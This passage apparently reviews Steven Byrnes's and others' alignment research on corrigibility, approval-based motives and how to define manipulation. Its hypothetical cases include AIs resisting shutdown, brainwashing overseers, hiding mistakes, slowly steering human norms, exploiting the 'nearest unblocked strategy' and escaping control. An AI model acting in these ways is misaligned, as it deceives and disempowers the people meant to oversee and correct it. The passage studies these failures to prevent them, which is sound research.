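In the desire-first pathway, Bob starts out loving wine and gets excited when other people talk about it. He therefore begins to admire them, and Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes suspects that Bob's enthusiasm also affects how he imagines other people feel about his hobby. Byrnes used to describe this as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, which a smart AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist in an agent with no false beliefs, but he hasn't worked out the details.

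In the person-first pathway, the programmers could make the AGI want the approval of someone they trust, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. They could choose Hugh, but not which of his preferences the AGI would try to satisfy. The easiest way to get his approval is to make a good impression. In the desire-first pathway, they would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. This would not make it safe by itself, since any agent with goals benefits from understanding the world. But the enjoyment might develop into pride in being clear and honest with others, which is how Byrnes explains his own scruples about lying.

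Byrnes would still make the AGI want some approval from real people, because it is supposed to share what it learns with them. He admits that he likes the desire-first idea partly because it is familiar from his own temperament. He also finds it strangely convoluted, and thinks nobody who knew about algorithms but not about humans would have thought of it. The evidence so far is mostly his own introspection, and many people who love understanding things are not especially truthful.

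### Mixing two kinds of desire

Pride in being honest is about how one acts, whereas a consequentialist desire is about how the future turns out. A restaurant customer might pay a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, over and over. He is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting some entertainment for his money.

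In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes argued that an AI can't be corrigible, in the narrow sense of accepting shutdown, if all of its desires are about future states of the world. In his example, even an AI that wants whatever future its overseer would prefer might resist shutdown, take her brain apart to find out what she prefers, and then create that future. This is a serious problem for the 2019 pointer, which was supposed to make an AI respect the off-switch, because pointing only to the outcomes people want is not enough to do that.

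Byrnes proposed that the AI give each plan two scores and combine them. For an AI that makes paperclips, one score would measure how well the plan fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and the other how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The second idea is partly about what happens along the way. If it were only that humans will end up in control, the AI could take power now and give it back much later.

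Suppose running one factory scores 3 for paperclips and 9 for control, while seizing the world's steel scores 10 and 0. With equal weights, running the factory averages 6 and seizing the steel averages 5, so the AI runs the factory. If paperclips count double, seizing the steel averages 6.7 and running the factory averages 5, so the AI seizes the steel.

Byrnes answered three objections. The first was that the idea of humans being in control might break down in unfamiliar situations. He suggested that the AI could notice when the things it associates with control no longer go together, and then give the plan a lower score or ask a person, but he called this a hard and open question. The second was that the AI might modify itself to remove its desire to keep humans in control. He replied that the AI wouldn't choose such a plan because it would score badly for control, though the AI might still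 change itself by accident. The third was that such an AI would be less effective than one that cares only about outcomes. He replied that people also care about things other than outcomes and have still invented rocket engines, but he accepted that an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them.

The first commenter to respond argued that control depends on what would happen if people wanted to turn the AI off. An AI that only wants button presses and shutdowns to occur together could satisfy that desire by manipulating people into never pressing the button. Another critic has since argued that an AI's desires about its own actions don't automatically pass to the next AI it builds, just as a person who hates picking up insects can happily build a robot to do it. This matters more for a desire such as not telling lies oneself than for "the humans will remain in control", which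 also covers what the next AI does.

### Whether the desires about outcomes would win

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes debates himself, as a pessimist and an optimist, about an AGI with two motives. Its Sympathy Reward makes it want people to feel pleasure, and it is also proud of following society's norms. The pessimist fears that it will slowly change the norms, without ever breaking one, until they allow it to fill the universe with hedonium.

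The paperclip AI could do something similar by encouraging people, over thirty years, to leave industry to it. They would agree to every step, so the plan might score 8 for paperclips and 6 for control. With equal weights, it averages 7 and beats the factory. If the weight on control is doubled, the factory wins again, 7 to 6.7. But if the AI then finds a subtler version of the slow plan that scores 7 for control, that version wins with 7.3. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which they rule out one bad plan and the AI finds the closest one they forgot to rule out.

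Joe Carlsmith, another alignment researcher, acknowledges the same concern in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He still expects much of the safety that comes from an AI's motives to depend on something like virtue or rule-following, rather than on the AI wanting the same long-term future as people. He doesn't think these virtues have to be humanlike, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a chance to go rogue.

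Byrnes's optimist asks why the AGI's pride should be short-sighted. An AGI that was proud of respecting people would notice that it was gradually steering their norms, and would object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant AGI could plan ahead. The pessimist replies that this makes pride another desire about the future, when the optimist had praised it for not being one. The optimist answers that people take pride in the story of their whole lives, which can include both being kind today and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that the two will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the AGI will give the future enough weight when they do.

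The optimist then offers a stronger argument. If Sympathy Reward were extremely strong, the AGI would force bliss on everyone, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. At some strength in between, it should influence the AGI without overriding everything else. Ordinary people seem to be in that range, since they wouldn't force anyone into a machine that produces pleasant illusions. The pessimist suspects that humanity as a whole may be heading toward such machines anyway.

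Byrnes concluded that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, though an AGI could still go wrong this way if its motives were badly balanced. The argument about strength supports only that limited conclusion. A balance that works when an AGI can run one factory may fail when it can run the whole economy, because it could then gain much more by cheating.

### Whether decency depends on getting caught

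Byrnes also considers whether an AGI would stay honest if nobody could catch it lying. He says that when he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could plan lies with no chance of discovery, so it would never picture getting caught. Approval Reward would then make agents cooperate only if they had roughly equal power. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could also brainwash people into adoring it.

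The optimist points out that people can be motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without planning to brainwash the cartoon character. He also notes that Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies that wouldn't much bother the other person, but hardly minds disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, provided he is confident that he is right. Byrnes cares about being honest and correct, and he is proud of being so. An AGI that was merely afraid of getting caught would be no safer, since it would wait until it had a good enough plan.

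The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might object, because people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great, though not absolute, power in Singapore. The optimist also suggests that programmers might find the mechanism behind this need for contact and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma, in which the old lessons lose their meaning without new reactions from real people. A superintelligence might also be able to control those reactions, and then continued contact would not keep it honest.

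Byrnes sided with the view that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. His candidate for that is the desire-first pathway. The evidence from humans is limited. A reader commenting on the bargain with the aliens guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep accepting worse and worse offers, and thought that the risk of punishment explains more of human decency than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible, not how common they are.

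## Whether helping people achieve their goals can be defined

In 2019 Byrnes left the choice of f, or of the hypothetical question, to philosophy. By May 2026 he suspected that philosophy had no usable answer. He had liked the pointer because it follows people's goals as they change. But an AI that talks to people can also change their goals, which may be easier than achieving them.

Suppose again that the assistant is helping Ana with her grant application. It gives her a 20 per cent chance of winning the grant, and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of persuading her to switch to a smaller goal that she is sure to reach. If f is "Ana achieves her goals", persuading her to switch scores 0.9 and working on the application scores 0.2. A ban on influencing her goals would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from mentioning that the grant would require her to move abroad, which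 might be a good reason to give it up. So the designer needs to distinguish advice from manipulation. Corrigibility requires the same distinction, since an AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the off-switch or by persuading its supervisor not to press it.

### How people draw the line

Byrnes looks for that line in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), starting with how people see one another. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of her hand, but can predict that she will end up drinking it, and says that she wants it. Byrnes argues that people intuitively treat this wanting as having no cause. When they do find a cause, the person seems less free. For example, someone who learns that an empty stomach releases a hormone that causes hunger may feel slightly like a puppet.

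People then explain an action by tracing its causes back to somebody's uncaused will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people trace the action through you to Bob, so Bob manipulated you. Empowering someone means letting more things happen because of her own will. People also tend to call an influence they like "counsel" and one they dislike "manipulation".

Byrnes expects a capable AGI to know that people's choices have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and other people's advice, and to predict people from those causes. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't worry about overriding what the rocks would have chosen, and he suspects that an AGI will increasingly see people the same way. The concept of manipulation depends on the idea that a person's decisions start with them, and the better an AGI predicts the person, the less use it has for that idea.

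An inaccurate mental model can be harmless. For example, a NASA engineer walking at night can see the moon as following her and still plot a course to it, because she uses a different model at work. Byrnes thinks the same separation would be dangerous in an AGI, because it would plan its conversations with an accurate model of people while its desire not to manipulate them would still depend on an inaccurate one. He sees something similar in people who get good at influencing others and call it inspiration or leadership.

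A confused everyday concept can still have a sound one close to it. One commenter defined deception without mentioning free will: A deceives B when A's falsehoods or half-truths give B false beliefs, and B acts on them in a way that serves A. Byrnes accepted that such definitions may exist, and said he had brought up free will partly to show that nobody should assume they do. The commenter's definition covers Bob's button, but not an assistant that changes what Ana wants by telling her true things. Byrnes was looking for what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that still works when a powerful AI optimises for it.

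### Candidate definitions

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested penalising an AI for any difference between what a person values and what she would value if the AI did nothing. He offered this only as a stopgap, because it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people value for its own sake. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes her plan to go there, whereas telling her harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much she cares about pigs, which is the kind of change he wants to prevent.

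Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his criticism. The distinction does help Ana's assistant, which could tell her about the move abroad but not try to change her ambition. A reader of Harms's proposal noticed another fault in it. Suppose a cult is recruiting Ana and will succeed if the assistant does nothing. Her values under the do-nothing policy are then the cult's values, so the assistant gets a penalty for protecting her.

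Byrnes's remaining objection was that he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI this goal. His methods work only for goals that are simple and concrete, that concern people's feelings, or that a program can check. He has the same objection to using what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection as the baseline. Both objections reflect a limit of his methods rather than a flaw in the definitions, and he offers no opinion on whether the definitions would suit language models.

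Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes avoiding the question of what people want. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power, so an AI could instead increase people's power over the future. The usual measure of this power, called empowerment, is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Someone who can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable futures has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner with a choice of two has 1 bit. Cannell cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a simple grid world opened a door for another agent and got out of its way, without knowing that agent's goal. When the assistant planned less far ahead, it blocked the other agent's path to keep the other agent from making a poor choice.

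Byrnes objected in the comments that such an AI might brainwash someone on Monday to want more power, so that she would gather more of it from Tuesday on. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI would do better to create the wealth itself. In 2026 Byrnes added that an AGI can't learn what manipulation means to people by considering its own case. It would protect its goals only in order to achieve them, whereas people are still finding out what they want and care how that process goes. Cannell replied that empowering people is not the same as not manipulating them, and that manipulation might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term power. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do. That may be true, but it means that the goal of empowering people doesn't define the line between helping and manipulating them.

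Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defines what he calls Vingean agency in terms of the observer's ignorance: you recognise an agent when you can predict the result but not the steps, as when a novice watches a chess grandmaster. Byrnes found this intriguing, because temperature is also a legitimate concept that only makes sense to someone who isn't tracking every particle. But if an AI brainwashed Byrnes into wanting paperclips and he then made a clever plan to get them, he would still count as a Vingean agent.

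Demski's reply drew on a later idea he calls legitimacy. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which people defer to their own future opinions. If I learn that I will later believe X with probability p, I should believe it with probability p now. The principle fails when I expect to be drunk, forgetful or deceived. Demski calls a way of changing one's mind legitimate if one would defer to its result in this way. Many people refuse heroin even though they know that trying it would make them want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Likewise, Ana might defer to the opinion she would form after talking with a former grant-holder, but not after a month of flattery about her talent for other work.

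Demski has begun to consider how to train for this. A fast, capable system would learn to predict where people's slow but trustworthy thinking leads, and would value their feedback as information as long as it judged the feedback legitimate. Demski concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and that the answer is probably as complex as human values. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a better word than "not manipulative", but that it still referred to a mix of desires and was not a True Name.

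The remaining candidate is an AI that gives people relevant information and doesn't care what they conclude. Byrnes says this fits everyday intuitions well, but he rejects it. He thinks AGI's most important job is to work out surprising truths about AI risk and explain them, and that nobody can explain something unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A commenter suggested that the AI could try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments without trying to change their verdict. This looks like the best available fix, since a good teacher can want students to understand an argument without wanting them to accept it, but the suggestion leaves open who decides which arguments people need to understand.

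### Two replies to the whole argument

Wentworth replied that a usable concept of non-manipulation probably exists because any general intelligence needs one. A general intelligence solves a problem by breaking it into smaller problems and assigning each to a part of itself. One part could make its own task easier by overwriting another part's goal, but if the parts did this all the time, the mind would never finish anything. So the parts must have some way to avoid manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do it. He called his argument frustratingly non-constructive because it doesn't show what that way is.

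Byrnes answered with the example of a wet wool sweater that he wants to wear in ten minutes. Drying it on high heat would shrink it, and he doesn't solve that problem by ceasing to care how he looks, because that wider goal stays at the back of his mind. An AI could likewise keep its supervisor's preferences at the back of its mind and feel bad when it violated them, which he thinks many people already treat as the default plan. Wentworth said it was likelier that Byrnes would focus only on drying the sweater, and that people do lose track of their purposes this way. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice and learn from it. The analogy breaks down here because a supervisor whose mind the AI has changed may have no regrets, whereas the man who shrinks his sweater is sorry afterwards.

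Seth Herd, who had criticised a draft of the post, accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks human judgement can draw one that is good enough. People would tell an instruction-following AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. In his example, an AI fond of pink ponies admits to its user that it plans to keep describing the future in ways that make ponies look good. The user can then allow or forbid this.

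Another commenter said he would turn such an AI off, so it would have a reason to steer him away from asking. It would then be searching for whatever got past both him and its own test for manipulation. Herd replied that an AI which truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation, and would have to fool itself to get past the test. This is a good answer if the AI cares more about following instructions than about ponies. Herd grants that training may not produce that ranking in the kind of AGI Byrnes studies. Byrnes adds that an AI could gradually shift the human judgement that is supposed to determine what counts as manipulation.

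### Asking the person as she is now

Two months before the post on manipulation, Byrnes returned to the question from 2019 of whether the person would approve if the AI told her what it was doing. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents Christiano's version, in which an AI does whatever its overseer would rate most highly. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes tries to keep this idea without the training methods Christiano proposed for it, which he doesn't think would work well.

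The timing of Hugh's rating matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Arthur has made a mistake. If he confesses, Hugh will rate that at 4. If he hides it, Hugh will be deceived and rate the work at 9, but Hugh would now rate the plan of hiding it at −8. An agent that wants high future ratings hides the mistake, while one that goes by Hugh's present opinion of the plan confesses. Demski had pointed out that the second agent resembles one that judges changes to its goals by its current goals, as Tom did when he refused the button.

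Demski also described two obstacles. The real Hugh can't inspect billions of plans written in a format he can't read, so the agent needs a learned imitation of him, which may be wrong. The imitation is also limited to Hugh's knowledge, so it can't evaluate a plan to explore a branch of physics he has never heard of. Christiano's answer is to imagine a Hugh with many assistants, powerful computers and a very long time to think.

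Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the arrangement can work in a capable mind. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad. Alex might still go ahead if he has strong enough reasons to. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that the post gave an example of something brains can do, not a plan.

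The approach would stop a single act of brainwashing, but it might not stop a slow change like the one in the paperclip AI's thirty-year plan, because Hugh's views could shift a little with each step he approves.

### The case for corrigibility

Christiano is less worried about drift. He argues that an AI considering an action because the action is manipulative can easily predict that the overseer would object. Predicting this takes less skill than inventing the deception, and a smarter AI should predict it better. He also doesn't think anyone has to define corrigibility first, though he gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept to find.

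Christiano also expects corrigibility to correct itself. An AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that she wants that idea to be more accurate, so it helps her improve it and builds successors that do the same. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because the AI drifts back to the path after a misstep instead of falling. He admits that some small errors would still be fatal, and that learned corrigibility offers no protection if the AI's predictions fail in unfamiliar situations. His argument about manipulation covers an AI that chooses a sentence because it misleads, but doesn't clearly cover an AI that looks through a thousand truthful descriptions of the grant and picks the one after which Ana tends to agree with it.

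Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal. He introduces the idea in *0. CAST* (2024), which thanks Byrnes among others for early feedback. If an AI wants to cure cancer and also to accept correction, the first desire gives it reasons to resist correction. Harms would have it want only to help certain people, its "principals", to guide it and fix its flaws. He thinks this is a much simpler target than human values. He also thinks a near miss would be recoverable, because a mostly corrigible AI lets people make it more so, while one that wants a mixture of paperclips and staples will defend both desires. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

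Such an AI would have no cause of its own to steer people towards, and so less motive to manipulate them. Byrnes doubts that an AI can do without such causes. He thinks the climate activists who achieve most are the ones who want climate change to stop, not just to be good activists, and he suspects that an AGI would need a similar direct interest in results to solve hard new problems. He holds this view tentatively, and it may be his main disagreement with Harms.

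Harms's proposal has other weaknesses. An AI with no values of its own would build a bioweapon for its principals after checking that they meant it. His first formula defined a person's power as the value she gets by acting on her own values minus the value she would get by acting on random ones. If those are 10 and 5, her power is 5. An AI could raise it to 60 by booby-trapping her other options until a random choice was worth −50. Harms has since called the minus sign a big problem. In October 2025, he told Rob Wiblin that the approach was "extremely dangerous" and that he would rather stop the race to superintelligence. Almost nobody had tested the approach in practice at that time.

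### An agent that wants to find and share the truth

In July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes concluded that corrigibility, in Christiano's broad sense, "seems strictly worse and harder" than the goal of building what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". This AI would have read-only access to every book and website, think about how the world could survive the arrival of superintelligence, and tell people what it found whether or not they liked it. He hopes to get its honesty from the desire-first pathway, in which a love of understanding grows into pride in being clear and truthful.

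Byrnes gives several reasons for preferring it. He assumes that when one group has brain-like AGI, others will be at most a year or two behind, and that somebody must use AGI to protect the world from a rogue one. A corrigible assistant would help people with whatever they were already doing, and most of them are not working on that protection. Motivation is a bigger problem. An AGI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. One that is proud of being helpful in the ordinary sense will still flatter them, because few people think it kind to keep arguing with someone who would rather drop the subject. If the AGI is proud of continuing to argue, it is the disagreeable nerd. Byrnes also dismisses Christiano's ravine as wishful thinking, at least for brain-like AGI, but gives little argument for this.

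These reasons count against an AGI motivated by approval. They are weaker against Harms's agent, which would want its principals to be able to correct it whether or not they were pleased with it. Against that agent, Byrnes has to rely on his other objections, that nobody can define "able to correct it" without defining what counts as manipulation, and that he wouldn't know how to give an AGI that goal.

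Byrnes writes of his own plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he expects the others to do worse. The AGI might be wrong or stumped, as people of the same temperament often are. If it were right, people might ignore it, unless it had first earned their trust in fields such as forecasting or mathematics. It might need to do dangerous research to understand the dangers. If it cared too little about the future, it would work on the wrong things, and if it cared too much, it would escape and act on its conclusions alone. He tentatively hopes for a level of concern in between, because some people seem to have it.

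The plan doesn't remove the problem of manipulation either. This AGI would work hard at changing people's minds, and Byrnes accepts that it could probably convince them of anything. It would have no rule against changing Ana's goals, so she would have to rely on it caring whether what it told her was true. If its makers got that motive wrong, a corrigible agent would let them try again, but a wish to find and share the truth would give this AGI no particular reason to. Byrnes answers that a botched attempt at corrigibility would be just as fatal. That is true if the mistake is bad enough, but Christiano and Harms were arguing about small mistakes.
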